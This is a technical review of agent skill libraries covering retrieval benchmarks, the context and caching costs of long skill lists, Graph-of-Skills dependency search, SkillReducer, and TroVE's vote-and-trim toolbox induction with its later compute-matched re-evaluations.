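Training a model on skill search helped far more than using a larger model. The small SkillRet model found 20 percentage points more of the needed skills than the same model before this training. Without this training, the model with 8 billion parameters found only 2 points more than the one with 0.6 billion. However, language models wrote both the training and test requests from skill descriptions, so these requests may resemble each other more than they resemble real users' requests.

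Results on a third benchmark suggest that these gains don't transfer reliably. Wang and colleagues tested the same small models on English and Chinese requests. The untrained Qwen3 model ranked a needed skill first for 43.1% of requests, SkillRet's model for 46.7% and SkillRouter's for 22.1%. A model the researchers trained on their own data reached 72.1%. The mix of languages may explain part of the difference, but a maintainer should still test a trained search model on requests for their own library before adopting it.

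### What better search cannot repair

Search can't find a skill that the library doesn't contain. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* tested whether an agent could make up for a missing skill by trying the task first and then rewriting the retrieved skills to suit it. When the collection included skills tailored to the tasks, rewriting raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2%. Without them, rewriting made no useful difference (38.4% before and 37.9% after).

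An agent can also fail when it has the right skills. Zheng and colleagues tested four coding agents, which succeeded in 14.9% of runs without skills and 32.7% with the correct ones, so even perfect search would have left about two-thirds of the runs unsuccessful. When given the first search result, the agents succeeded in 25.8% of runs with the strongest untrained system and 27.6% with SkillRouter. That difference is 16 of 900 runs, and the researchers didn't test it for statistical significance.

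Returning more results didn't solve the problem either. When SkillRouter passed on ten skills instead of one, success rose from 26.5% to 28.6% on tasks that needed several skills but fell from 29.9% to 26.0% on tasks that needed one. The best number of skills to return therefore depends on the task, and a fixed cutoff can't adjust for that.

Skills may also add little to what a strong model can already do. On 80 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, Kang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 65.8% of runs with their search and 65.5% without it, but the search lowered the average cost of a run from $0.86 to $0.78.

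The agent still has to recognise when a retrieved skill is useful. Su and colleagues gave models the descriptions of 50 search results and let them decide whether to load any. Qwen3-32B loaded a skill for 21.2% of questions when a correct one was in the list and for 14.3% when none was. GPT-5.4 was much more selective, loading one for 36.6% of questions when a correct skill was in the list and 3.6% when none was. But when the list always included a correct skill, agents across the eight models tested loaded skills just as often for questions they could answer without help as for those they couldn't (36.9% in both cases).

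## What a large library costs in context

A skill library uses context for the descriptions of all its listed skills and the bodies of those the agent loads.

Both costs recur, because a model remembers nothing between requests. According to Anthropic's *prompt caching*, a page of the Claude Code documentation, the program therefore re-sends the full context with each request, including all earlier messages and tool results. An agent usually makes a new request after every action, so a long task can take dozens. The total is:

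tokens = N × d × R + sum of (b × r) over the loaded skills

Here N is the number of listed skills, d the tokens per description and R the number of requests in the task. For each loaded skill, b is the length of the body and r the number of requests that include it. The table assumes 100 tokens per description, 50 requests, and two bodies of 2,500 tokens that are in context for the last 40 requests:

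| Skills listed | Descriptions, per request | Descriptions, whole task | Bodies, whole task | Share of a 200,000-token window taken by the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 1% |
| 200 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 10% |
| 2,000 | 200,000 | 10,000,000 | 200,000 | 100% |

With 20 skills, the skill bodies take up twice as many tokens as the list, but with 2,000, the list takes up 50 times as many as the bodies and leaves no room for the task. The same list would take up a fifth of the million-token context window in Anthropic's newest models.

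The figure of 100 tokens is Anthropic's estimate. *SkillReducer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that descriptions averaged 27 to 48 tokens in three collections of public skills, so a real list may use half as many tokens. A description of the maximum length, 1,024 characters, would be about 250 tokens.

### What prompt caching changes

As a model processes text, it computes intermediate results that let it refer back to earlier tokens. According to OpenAI, a prompt cache stores these results so the provider doesn't have to recompute them when the next request begins with the same text. A list of skill descriptions is well suited to caching because it rarely changes during a task.

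Caching makes it much cheaper to send the same skill list repeatedly. Anthropic's *Pricing* sets the cost of storing text for five minutes at 1.25 times the normal input price. Reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price on most models and a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5, which normally charges $4 per million input tokens. On that model, sending a 200-skill list 50 times costs $4.00 without caching and about $0.30 with it: $0.10 to store the list and about $0.20 to read it 49 times. For 2,000 skills, the cost falls from $40 to about $3. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* lists discounts from 50% for GPT-4o to 90% for GPT-5.2, and reports that caching can also cut latency by up to about 80%.

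These sums assume that the cache doesn't expire and the skill list stays the same. If saving a new skill during a task changes a list near the start of the prompt, the provider has to reprocess everything after the change.

Anthropic's *Context windows* states that cached text still occupies the context window and that caching affects only its price. Cached tokens also count toward the 100,000-token threshold above which Claude Haiku 5.5 prompts cost five times as much, so a list of 2,000 skills would put every request in the higher price band.

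Caching doesn't make the list less distracting either, because the model uses the stored results to refer back to the text. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the context grows. It is still unclear how much of this decline a skill list causes, because Song and Wei's estimate of context overhead has wide uncertainty.

### What products do when the list is too long

Coding agents limit how much context a large library uses by capping the length of the skill list. In December 2025, Claude Code allowed 15,000 characters, or about 4,000 tokens, enough for about 40 skills at 100 tokens each. According to the blog post *claude code skills not triggering* (2025), Claude Code left skills that didn't fit out of the list it gave the model, instructed the model not to use unlisted skills, and didn't warn the user.

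The current version of Claude Code budgets 1% of the context window for the skill list, enough for about 100 descriptions of 100 tokens each in a million-token window. When the list exceeds this budget, Claude Code keeps every skill's name but removes descriptions, starting with the skills the user invokes least. It also truncates any entry longer than 1,536 characters.

This rule protects the skills in regular use, but the agent may use a skill even less once its description is gone. A newly saved skill could also be at a disadvantage because it has no record of use yet. In *The Skills My Agent Could Not See*, Crosley, a user with 84 installed skills, reports that five reached the model as names without descriptions, including testing-philosophy and web-performance. The files on disk had good descriptions, and Crosley found the problem by accident.

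When the skill list is too long, Codex instead shortens descriptions first, then leaves out whole skills and shows a warning. OpenAI caps the list at about 2% of the context window, or 8,000 characters if the window's size is unknown. In a window of a million tokens, 2,000 skills would get 10 tokens each, which a name and file path could easily use up. Both companies advise putting the main use case at the start of a description, where it is least likely to be cut.

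Users can also make room by having Claude Code list a chosen skill by name only or hide it from the model. The command /skill-doctor reports how much context each skill uses and which ones nobody has ever invoked. Users can raise the budget too, but that brings back the context use that the cap was meant to limit.

These caps don't apply to skill bodies. In Claude Code, a loaded body stays in the conversation, and loading an identical copy again adds only a short note. When the conversation gets too long, Claude Code summarises it and restores the first 5,000 tokens of each loaded skill, starting with the most recent, up to 25,000 tokens in total. An agent that has loaded many skills can therefore lose the instructions of the older ones partway through a task.

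### Showing every skill or searching for a few

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-of-Skills*, measured how token use grows when the agent has access to the whole library. They ran GPT-5.2 Codex on SkillsBench with 200 to 2,000 skills. The agent had either the full library, up to eight skills from an embedding search, or up to eight from a search that follows dependencies between skills. The reward is the average task score out of 100, and tokens are in millions per task:

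| Skills | Full library: reward | Tokens | Embedding search: reward | Tokens | Dependency search: reward | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32.5 | 1.85 | 21.2 | 1.06 | 32.1 | 1.36 |
| 500 | 26.0 | 1.93 | 20.7 | 1.10 | 31.4 | 1.16 |
| 1,000 | 27.4 | 3.19 | 21.5 | 1.24 | 34.4 | 1.38 |
| 2,000 | 26.7 | 5.84 | 23.8 | 1.11 | 31.3 | 1.14 |

With the full library in context, token use tripled as the library grew from 500 to 2,000 skills. Each additional skill added about 2,600 tokens per task, as many as sending a 100-token description 26 times. With either search, the total stayed between 1.06 and 1.38 million tokens. These totals include cached tokens, so the difference in price would be smaller than the difference in tokens.

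The saving also depends on how many tokens the task itself uses. With 1,000 skills, dependency search reduced GPT-5.2 Codex's total token use by 57%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's by only 11% and MiniMax M2.7's by 8%. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, it cut Sonnet's average from 1.52 million tokens to about 27,000, because these short tasks need little context besides the skills.

Embedding search used fewer tokens but produced worse results. On SkillsBench with 1,000 skills, it lowered the reward from 25.0 to 19.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 17.2 to 10.4 for MiniMax M2.7. With dependency search, the rewards were 31.0 and 18.7. The researchers ran each setting only twice and didn't test individual differences for significance, but the three methods ranked in the same order for all three models.

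Embedding search improved task success in the preselection tests in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, so the loss is not inevitable. Those tests used different models from *Graph-of-Skills* and showed the agent descriptions of the skills, whereas the search in *Graph-of-Skills* returned excerpts of at most 2,400 characters per skill, with the location of the full text.

Liu, Li and colleagues attribute the loss to missing prerequisites. A request usually names the main job but not the file converter or setup tool that the job also needs. In a task that involved counting pedestrians in video, dependency search returned skills for extracting frames, counting people and analysing images. The agent scored 0.417 with dependency search, 0.267 with the full library and 0.041 with embedding search.

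### How the dependency graph works

Graph-of-Skills stores the library as a graph, in which each skill is a point and arrows connect related skills. It builds the graph before any task begins:

1. A program extracts each skill's name, purpose, inputs, outputs and tools. A language model fills in important fields that the documentation lacks.
2. If one skill's outputs sufficiently match another's inputs, the program draws a dependency arrow from the producer to the consumer.
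3. For each skill, the program picks up to eight likely relatives, and a language model decides whether they are related. It can add further dependencies or mark skills as steps in one workflow, similar in topic, or interchangeable.

Considering only eight candidates per skill avoids comparing every pair. Construction cost $0.29 for 200 skills and $2.36 for 2,000.

When a request arrives, embedding and keyword searches pick the starting skills, and the system then spreads their scores along the arrows. The method is a form of Personalized PageRank, a relative of the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages. It repeats this update until the scores settle:

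new scores = α × starting scores + (1 − α) × scores received from linked skills

The constant α controls how much weight stays with the skills that matched the request. Scores can spread in both directions along the arrows, but for dependencies they spread more strongly backward, from a skill to what it needs.

Suppose extract-pdf-tables produces a table for plot-monthly-totals, which produces a chart for build-slide-deck. A request for a chart matches only plot-monthly-totals, which starts with a score of 1. If α is 0.5 and three-quarters of the passed-on score goes backward, one update leaves plot-monthly-totals with 0.5, extract-pdf-tables with 0.375 and build-slide-deck with 0.125. The extraction skill now ranks well even though nothing in the request refers to PDFs. The system then adjusts the ranking by how well each skill's text matches the request and returns the highest-ranked skills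 that fit within 12,000 characters.

When the search could move only forward along the graph, GPT-5.2 Codex's reward with 1,000 skills fell from 34.4 to 25.3, because the search filled its limited space with skills that use the result. The reward was 29.3 when the search did not spread along the graph at all.

That last figure also shows that the graph accounts for only about 5 of the 13 points separating the full system from plain embedding search. The version without spreading still combined embeddings with keywords and reranked the results. It scored higher than the full library's 27.4 and used 0.89 million tokens instead of 3.19 million, so a maintainer could get much of the benefit without building a graph.

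A separate test of the search alone used the same starting skills, reranker and text budget with and without the graph. In a library of 200 skills, the search found 57.5% of the needed skills that were available with the graph and 54.2% without it, a gain with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 6.6 points. The gain may be small partly because 59 of the 200 skills had no links. The graph can also miss prerequisites. In a task about earthquake signals, the agent succeeded with the full library but failed with dependency search, which had found only some of the skills the task required.

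### Bloat inside a single skill

Search can reduce the number of skills in context, but the agent still has to process the full body of each skill it loads. In the three collections that Gao and colleagues studied, the average body length was between 1,400 and 5,922 tokens. The largest collection had 55,315 skills from GitHub, and 26.4% of them had no description.

The researchers had a language model classify 15,107 passages from the bodies of 90 skills. It labelled 38.5% as core rules, meaning instructions to follow, 40.7% as background, 12.9% as examples, 7.6% as templates and only 0.3% as repeats of other text. By this classification, most of the bulk is explanation and illustration, which a search for duplicates wouldn't find.

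The SkillReducer tool shortens skill descriptions and bodies separately. For a description, it removes phrases one group at a time and checks whether a model still picks the right skill from six candidates, including four similar skills and an invented decoy. It then tests the shorter version in Claude Code and restores phrases if the agent no longer calls the skill. Of 600 skills, 252 passed this test on the first try, 245 needed phrases restored and 39 kept their original description. The agent didn't call the other 64 even with their original descriptions.

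The tool shortened descriptions by 48% on average, but this overstates the saving. For 429 of the 600 skills, the description was missing or short, so the tool first wrote a new one and measured the reduction from that. The list of these skills may even get longer, though the skills should be easier to find. Choosing among six candidates is also an easy test, and a phrase that is unnecessary there may be needed to distinguish the skill from hundreds of others.

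To shorten a skill's body, SkillReducer condenses the core rules and keeps them in the main file. It moves background, examples and templates into separate files, each with a note on when to open it. A model checks that no important content is missing, and an agent then tries five generated tasks. If the agent does worse than with the original skill, the tool moves the missing material back. This shortened the main file by 39% on average, or about 1,000 tokens.

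Shortening the skills barely changed task scores. Across the 600 skills, the average was 0.684 without a skill, 0.722 with the original and 0.742 with the shortened version. The shortened version did at least as well as the original for 86% of skills. Gao and colleagues interpret the higher average as evidence that removing inessential text reduces distraction. However, the shortening tool corrected its output using the same kind of tasks as those used for scoring, and in two smaller comparisons of 50 skills each, the shortened versions scored about 0.01 lower than the originals. The results are stronger evidence that shorter skills save tokens than that they improve the work.

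The SkillsBench check by Gao and colleagues adds little, because the agent passed 86 of the 87 tasks without any skill and all 87 with each version. Their test was probably much easier than the one in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, where Claude Opus 4.6 passed only 35.4% of runs without skills.

The most common way to damage a skill was to move an example out of the main file when it also served as a rule. If a skill for writing reports shows the required date format only in a sample report, an agent that reads just the main file won't know the format. The researchers attribute a third of the 84 declines to real losses of this sort, and the rest to noise or to skills that made no difference in the first place. The method of shortening also matters. At the same length, SkillReducer's versions scored 0.909 on average, compared with 0.866 for versions a language model rewrote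 more briefly and 0.791 for versions with the end cut off.

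## Toolbox induction by agreement and trimming

TroVE keeps the skill library itself small, whereas search and shortening limit how much of a large library reaches the model's context. Its library is a toolbox, in which every skill is a function. TroVE adds a function only if it belongs to the program that wins a vote among several programs for the same question. Every 200 questions, it also deletes functions that are rarely used. Neither rule needs correct answers or a training set, so TroVE can build the toolbox while it works through a stream of new questions.

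A small toolbox also makes search unnecessary. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues point out that every TroVE prompt for reusing a function contains the whole toolbox.

### Fifteen programs for one question

TroVE starts with an empty toolbox and takes the questions in the order of the dataset. For each question, the model writes 15 Python programs, five in each of three modes:

- In IMPORT mode, the prompt lists the toolbox and asks for a solution that uses its functions.
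- In CREATE mode, the prompt asks for a new function that could also help with other questions, and a solution that calls it.
- In SKIP mode, the model gets only the primitive functions, as in the PRIMITIVE baseline.

Wang, Neubig and Fried first tried letting the model choose one mode per question, but the results were much worse.

Suppose a table gives the price of apples over five weeks as 2, 4, 3, 9 and 7, and the question asks for the median. In order, the prices are 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9, so the median is 4. A program that computes the mean instead prints 5, and one that takes the middle price without sorting prints 3. The toolbox already contains column_mean and sort_column. In this invented case, the 15 programs print the following:

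| Mode | Outputs |
|---|---|
| IMPORT | 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 |
| CREATE | 4, 4, 4, 4, error |
| SKIP | 5, 5, 4, 3, error |

TroVE then chooses a program:

1. It runs all 15 programs and discards the two that crash.
2. It counts the answers. Seven programs print 4, five print 5 and one prints 3, so the answer is 4.
3. Among the seven programs that print 4, it looks for the one with the fewest operations. Suppose two CREATE programs tie with six operations each and the others need more.
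4. It takes whichever of the two comes first in the list. That program's function, median_of_column, joins the toolbox.

The paper describes the number of operations as a count of function calls, but its appendix defines it as the nesting depth of each expression in the program, summed over all expressions.

Because of this tie-break, small differences in program length can also determine whether a correct function enters the toolbox. If the SKIP program that printed 4 had been the shortest, TroVE would have given the same answer but saved nothing, even though four programs contained a working median function.

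### One vote or two

TROVE's released code doesn't follow its paper exactly. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TROVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) found that the code votes in two stages, first picking a winner within each mode and then voting among the three winners.

In the apple example, this changes the answer. Among the IMPORT programs, 5 wins by three votes to two. The winner is 4 among the CREATE programs and 5 among the SKIP programs. In the second vote, 5 beats 4 by two to one, although more than half of the working programs printed 4. TroVE would give the wrong answer and wouldn't save median_of_column. If the three winners all differed, the second vote would tie, and TroVE would take the shortest program's answer.

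When Sesterhenn and colleagues changed the code to hold a single vote, average accuracy on the MATH competition problems rose from 22% to 25%, with gains in all seven subjects. If the published results came from the released code, they slightly understate the accuracy of the method described in the paper.

### When a majority beats a single answer

Agreement means accepting the answer that most sampled solutions produce, without checking it against a known correct answer. It works when the model is more likely to reach the right answer than any particular wrong one.

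Suppose that only one wrong answer is possible, and that each program is right with probability p, independently of the others. Three programs produce a correct majority if all three are right or exactly two are:

P(correct majority of 3) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p = 0.6, this is 0.216 + 0.432, or about 0.65, so three programs do slightly better than one. With 15 programs, at least eight have to be right:

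P(correct majority of 15) = sum over k from 8 to 15 of C(15, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁵⁻ᵏ

Here C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose which k programs are right. The table shows how the vote amplifies whichever tendency the model has:

| Chance that one program is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

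Errors that the programs share can cancel the benefit of voting. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, where it tends to misread the question in the same way. A single program is then right 60% of the time overall. A majority vote of 15 programs is almost always right on the first half but right only 5% of the time on the second, so its overall accuracy is about 52.5%, lower than that of a single program. If the model had a 60% chance of being right on every question, the same vote would raise accuracy to 79%.

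Most real questions have many possible wrong answers, and if the wrong votes are scattered among them, the right answer can win with far less than half of the votes. Sesterhenn and colleagues measured the effect of voting on MATH with CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, the small model used in most of the TroVE experiments, by sampling programs in SKIP mode only. A single program was right on 14% of problems. Voting raised this to 18% with three programs, 21% with six and 24% with 15. Voting can help here because wrong answers vary and because the 14% is an average over easy and hard problems. If every problem had the same 14% chance and only one possible wrong answer, a vote of 15 would almost never be right.

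In the same experiment, at least one of the 15 programs was right on 43% of problems, so on about 19% of all problems the model found the right answer but the vote did not select it. Combining samples from several runs, for up to 75 programs per problem, did little to improve the results of voting.

Agreement also requires answers that a program can compare. Two correct solutions to an arithmetic question print the same number, but two correct reports or software fixes will rarely be identical. An agent doing such work would need another way to decide which results count as the same.

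### A correct answer doesn't make a correct function

The vote checks the answer to one question, but TroVE saves a function that it may call on many other questions. In the apple example, a function that sorts the prices and returns the third one would pass, but it would give the wrong median for a table with seven prices.

The random sample in which Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found is_multiple_of_12 also contains a real case:

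```python
def is_cube(x):
    return x ** 3 == x
```

This function should test whether a number is a perfect cube, but it tests whether the number equals its own cube. It returns True for 0, 1 and −1 but False for other perfect cubes, such as 8 and 27. It could have entered the toolbox because it happened to give the right result for the numbers in one question, or because most programs agreed on a wrong answer.

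A function can also do something other than its name suggests. In one example from the TroVE paper, calculate_remainder takes a list of numbers and a divisor, multiplies the numbers, and returns the remainder of the product. That presumably suited the question the model wrote it for, but a later program that used it to find the remainder of a sum would get the wrong result.

A stored mistake can then affect later votes. The five IMPORT programs draw on the same toolbox, so several of them may call the same faulty function and return the same wrong answer. In the apple example, all three IMPORT programs that printed 5 could have called column_mean, which works correctly but was the wrong function for the question. If such a program wins the vote, the function's use count also rises, which makes it less likely to be trimmed.

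Other checks give different guarantees. Unit tests run a function on inputs with known outputs, which someone has to supply. A test with the number 8 would have exposed the error in is_cube. Testing a function on held-out tasks, which weren't used to write it, shows whether it helps beyond its original question, but this usually requires known answers. A proof checker such as Isabelle guarantees that a lemma holds in every case its statement covers, but it can't show whether the lemma will be needed again.

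### How trimming works

TroVE trims its toolbox after every 200 questions. It removes each function that it has used fewer than λ times, where n is the number of questions so far:

λ = ½ × log₁₀(n)

Wang, Neubig and Fried chose a logarithm because they observed that the frequency of function use was logarithmically related to the amount of data. After 200 questions, log₁₀(200) is about 2.30 and λ is 1.15. A function can't have 1.15 uses, so it needs at least two to stay:

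| Questions so far | λ | Fewest uses needed to stay |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.15 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 12,400 | 2.05 | 3 |

The logarithm therefore makes almost no difference in practice. From 200 to 10,000 questions, the rule is to keep a function if TroVE has used it at least twice. Of the 11 datasets in the paper, only GQA, which has 12,578 questions about images, is long enough for the requirement to rise to three uses. The requirement would not reach four until after a million questions.

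Removing a function also affects earlier answers, because some accepted programs may depend on it. TroVE solves the affected questions again in IMPORT and SKIP modes, so that every final program uses only functions still in the toolbox. These questions made up less than 5% of each dataset. An answer TroVE has already given can therefore change later, which may matter if someone has acted on it.

Trimming made the toolboxes 74 to 90% smaller in an experiment that compared TroVE with and without it. Wang, Neubig and Fried describe the changes in accuracy and program complexity as slight. Because the trimming rule keeps almost any function with two uses, the reduction suggests that most functions that won a vote had been used at most once when TroVE removed them, and that agreement alone didn't prevent the toolbox from filling with single-use skills.

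But trimming can't explain every small toolbox in the paper. The precalculus part of MATH has 156 problems, so TroVE finished it before the first trim and still ended with only seven entries. Geometry, with 237 problems, reached one trim, after which TroVE could add functions for another 37 problems without checking how often it used those functions. Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and their colleagues list a trimming interval of 500 instead of 200 for their two reruns. With that setting, four of the seven MATH subjects would never reach a trim.

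### Functions that are new or rarely needed

The paper doesn't specify whether writing a function counts as its first use, or whether TroVE protects new functions from the next trim. Suppose TroVE adds a function after question 195 and trims after question 200. Without protection, the function needs one more use in those five questions to stay in the toolbox if creation counts as a use, and two if it doesn't.

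A simple calculation shows the size of the effect. Assume that TroVE adds a function at a random point between two trims, has no protection for new functions, and uses the function whenever a question calls for it. The chance of surviving the first trim is then:

| How often questions need the function | Survives if creation counts as a use | Survives if creation doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 90% | 80% |
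| 1 in 100 | 57% | 27% |
| 1 in 500 | 18% | 2% |

TabMWP has 5,376 questions, so a function that 1 in 500 of them needs would be useful about 11 times. The first trim would probably still remove it. The model could write it again when another question needed it, but the new version would be just as likely to be trimmed, and the IMPORT programs couldn't use the function in the meantime.

A protected period would help keep rarely needed functions. If no function could be trimmed until it had been in the toolbox for at least 200 questions, and creation counted as a use, at least 87% of the functions needed once in 100 questions would survive, and at least 33% of those needed once in 500. The toolbox would be larger between trims, because useless functions would also stay longer.

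Functions that pass the first trim are much less likely to be removed later, because the rule counts uses over the whole run. A function with two early uses stays until the threshold rises above two, even if TroVE never calls it again. On most of these datasets, it stays to the end. For an agent whose work changes over months, a lifetime count would keep skills for jobs it no longer does. Counting only recent uses would remove them, but it would also make it harder to keep a skill for a job that comes up once a year.

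The number of uses is also a poor measure of how much a function contributes. In a rerun on TabMWP, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found that total_cost appeared in 2,716 correct IMPORT programs and range_of_values in only five. Answering a question about a range still requires computing the range, and the model might find it harder to do without a rare, complicated function than without a common, simple one. TroVE's rule can't detect this because it counts uses without measuring whether the function improved the result. Removal rules based on task outcomes try to measure that improvement.

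### Results on eleven datasets

The main experiment compared TroVE with PRIMITIVE on seven subjects from MATH, three sets of questions about tables and GQA. All the results below are for CodeLlama-7B-Instruct:

| Dataset | Accuracy, PRIMITIVE | Accuracy, TroVE | Operations, PRIMITIVE | Operations, TroVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.15 | 0.25 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| Counting and probability | 0.14 | 0.26 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
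| Geometry | 0.06 | 0.08 | 15.1 | 25.4 |
| Intermediate algebra | 0.05 | 0.11 | 17.0 | 23.9 |
| Number theory | 0.16 | 0.25 | 12.3 | 11.2 |
| Prealgebra | 0.21 | 0.29 | 12.1 | 11.7 |
| Precalculus | 0.10 | 0.17 | 20.8 | 19.6 |
| TabMWP | 0.43 | 0.47 | 17.4 | 10.9 |
| WTQ | 0.20 | 0.21 | 24.3 | 9.2 |
| HiTab | 0.09 | 0.18 | 16.5 | 9.3 |
| GQA | 0.37 | 0.44 | 24.8 | 20.3 |

TroVE was more accurate than PRIMITIVE on all 11 datasets. It also beat INSTANCE, which writes new functions for every question, on ten of them and tied on precalculus. But PRIMITIVE had fewer programs per question to choose from, and later re-evaluations corrected for this.

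TroVE's programs were simpler than PRIMITIVE's on eight datasets, especially those with tables, because of the functions it wrote for them. One of these, get_match_after_condition, replaces several lines of pandas code by finding the row that meets a condition and returning a value from the row below it. TroVE's programs were more complex than PRIMITIVE's in algebra, geometry and intermediate algebra, so the paper's statement that TroVE consistently produces simpler solutions is too broad. Simpler programs were not always more accurate. On TabMWP, INSTANCE's programs averaged only 8.3 operations but were less accurate than those of both other methods.

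The toolboxes contain fewer new functions than their sizes suggest. On MATH, TroVE also saves import statements, such as the line that loads an equation solver from the mathematics library SymPy. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran TroVE and ignored these lines, they found only 15 functions across the final toolboxes for all seven subjects, and none for four of the subjects.

### The best of five runs

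Each published figure comes from the best of five runs. Choosing the best run requires knowing the correct answers, so a user with new questions couldn't do the same. Taking the best run also raises the expected score, because the highest of five results is partly due to luck.

The effect seems to be small. In the 2024 rerun on number theory, five runs averaged 25.8% and the best reached 27%. Sesterhenn and colleagues averaged 22% on all of MATH with the original code, slightly above the published 20%, so lucky runs can't account for the published accuracy. But the gap of about one point between the best run and the average on number theory is as large as TroVE's entire advantage over PRIMITIVE on WTQ.

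A test of question order also shows some signs of this selection. Wang, Neubig and Fried shuffled the questions of three datasets five times each and concluded that the original results fell well within the range of the shuffled ones. For algebra, though, the original accuracy was 0.25, above the shuffled runs' range of 0.23 to 0.24. The differences are small enough to support the conclusion that order has little effect on accuracy. Toolbox size varied more, with HiTab ending with five entries in the original order and eight to ten after shuffling.

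### Comparison with LATM, CREATOR and CRAFT

Wang, Neubig and Fried also ran TroVE with GPT-4 and compared it with three earlier methods for making tools:

- LATM, short for "Large Language Models as Tool Makers", writes one function for each type of task in advance. It uses a training set to write the function and a validation set to check it.
- CREATOR writes tools for each question and corrects them over several rounds. It doesn't share them between questions.
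- CRAFT builds its toolbox in advance from training questions. It generalises the functions, tests them and removes duplicates, then searches the toolbox for each new question.

The table shows accuracy, with the number of functions in parentheses where the paper gives it:

| Method | MATH algebra | TabMWP | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATM | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| CREATOR | 0.65 (875) | 0.81 (4,595) | 0.34 |
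| CRAFT | 0.68 (282) | 0.88 (181) | 0.45 (525) |
| TroVE | 0.72 (16) | 0.92 (38) | 0.44 (8) |

TroVE had the highest accuracy on algebra and TabMWP, and CRAFT was one point ahead on GQA. TroVE's toolboxes were far smaller in every case. Wang, Neubig and Fried report that TroVE's toolboxes are 79 to 98% smaller, which matches the comparison with CRAFT, since 38 functions are 79% fewer than 181 and eight are 98% fewer than 525.

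The accuracy figures for the other three methods come from CRAFT's paper, which weakens the comparison because the model versions, prompts and number of attempts per question may differ from those in the TroVE experiment. LATM's low scores may also reflect a poor fit with the data. LATM makes one function per type of task, which suits a set of near-identical questions, but TabMWP mixes medians, totals, rates of change and other quantities.

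The differences in toolbox size are too large for such details to explain. Removing duplicates before use can also shrink a toolbox considerably, though not as far as deleting unused functions. CRAFT, which removes duplicates, has 181 functions on TabMWP, compared with CREATOR's 4,595. CRAFT had to build its toolbox before seeing the test questions, while TroVE could track which functions it needed as it worked through them.

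Because TroVE runs without training data, it is also usable with weaker models. CRAFT reported nearly random results with CodeLlama, whereas TroVE improved that model on every dataset. On GQA, CodeLlama and GPT-4 both scored 0.44 with TroVE. Without it, GPT-4 led by 0.40 to 0.37. The TroVE paper suggests that GPT-4 is usually better at these tasks partly because it has seen libraries such as pandas many times in training. GQA's image functions, by contrast, were unfamiliar to both models.

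### Checking the programs by hand

A small toolbox could also make an agent's work easier to check. Six people checked WTQ solutions from TroVE, PRIMITIVE and INSTANCE. They took 17.5 seconds per TroVE solution, 31% less than for PRIMITIVE and 43% less than for INSTANCE. Their judgements of TroVE's solutions were 87% accurate, ten percentage points higher than for PRIMITIVE and slightly lower than for INSTANCE.

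Both kinds of function therefore made errors easier to spot, but only shared functions also saved time. One likely reason is that participants could recognise shared functions they had already understood in earlier solutions. TroVE's final toolbox for WTQ had 11 entries, whereas INSTANCE could present a new function with every question.

The study had only six participants, and their results varied. One was less accurate with TroVE than with the other methods, and one found INSTANCE faster to check than PRIMITIVE. The time saved also depends on the shared functions being correct. If a person reads a function such as is_cube only once and misses an error, that error can pass unnoticed in every later solution that calls it.

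## Whether toolbox gains come from reuse

TroVE was more accurate than PRIMITIVE on every dataset in its paper, but this doesn't show that the toolbox caused the gain, because TroVE also wrote 15 programs per question, used three kinds of prompt and chose answers by vote. If reuse explains the gain, correct solutions should call functions that TroVE saved from earlier questions, and accuracy should fall when the model has no access to the toolbox.

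### Three reuses in 3,201 problems

TroVE's logs weren't released, so in 2024 Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran it on the same 3,201 MATH problems with the same model. In its correct solutions, TroVE reused only two of the 15 functions in the final toolboxes: is_perfect_square in one solution and is_prime in two. Even if all three solutions would have failed without reuse, it would have added 0.1 percentage points to accuracy, compared with TroVE's published 8-point lead over PRIMITIVE on MATH.

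The count excludes saved import statements, because the model could have written a line such as "import math" without the toolbox. It also excludes functions that TroVE trimmed before the end of a run. At this scale, though, trimming removes only functions with fewer than two uses, so the count can't have missed a function that many solutions used.

A stored function could also help by serving as an example, even if no program calls it. To test this, the researchers switched off IMPORT mode, so the model never saw the toolbox. They kept the total at 15 programs by sampling eight in SKIP mode and seven in CREATE mode, and ran the test five times on each of four math subjects. Average accuracy rose in intermediate algebra, number theory (from 25.8% to 29.0%), and counting and probability, but fell slightly in geometry. The rise was statistically significant in two of the three subjects.

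Berlot-Attwell and colleagues conclude that the toolbox usually lowers accuracy, but their test probably changed more than reuse. TroVE's released code first holds a separate vote within each mode. Removing one mode raised the number of programs in each of these votes from five to seven or eight, which makes the votes more reliable. When Sesterhenn and colleagues later corrected the voting and kept the toolbox, TroVE reached 30% in number theory. The test is therefore good evidence that TroVE does about as well without its toolbox, but weak evidence that the toolbox lowers accuracy.

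### The same 15 programs for both methods

Sesterhenn and colleagues ran a compute-matched comparison, in which both methods get the same number of model calls. PRIMITIVE generated 15 programs per problem, as TroVE does, and chose an answer by the same kind of vote. Its accuracy on MATH rose from the published 12% to 24%, while TroVE scored 22% when they reran it. The published 12% is closest to PRIMITIVE's score with one program per problem, so the original paper seems to have compared 15 TroVE programs with one from PRIMITIVE.

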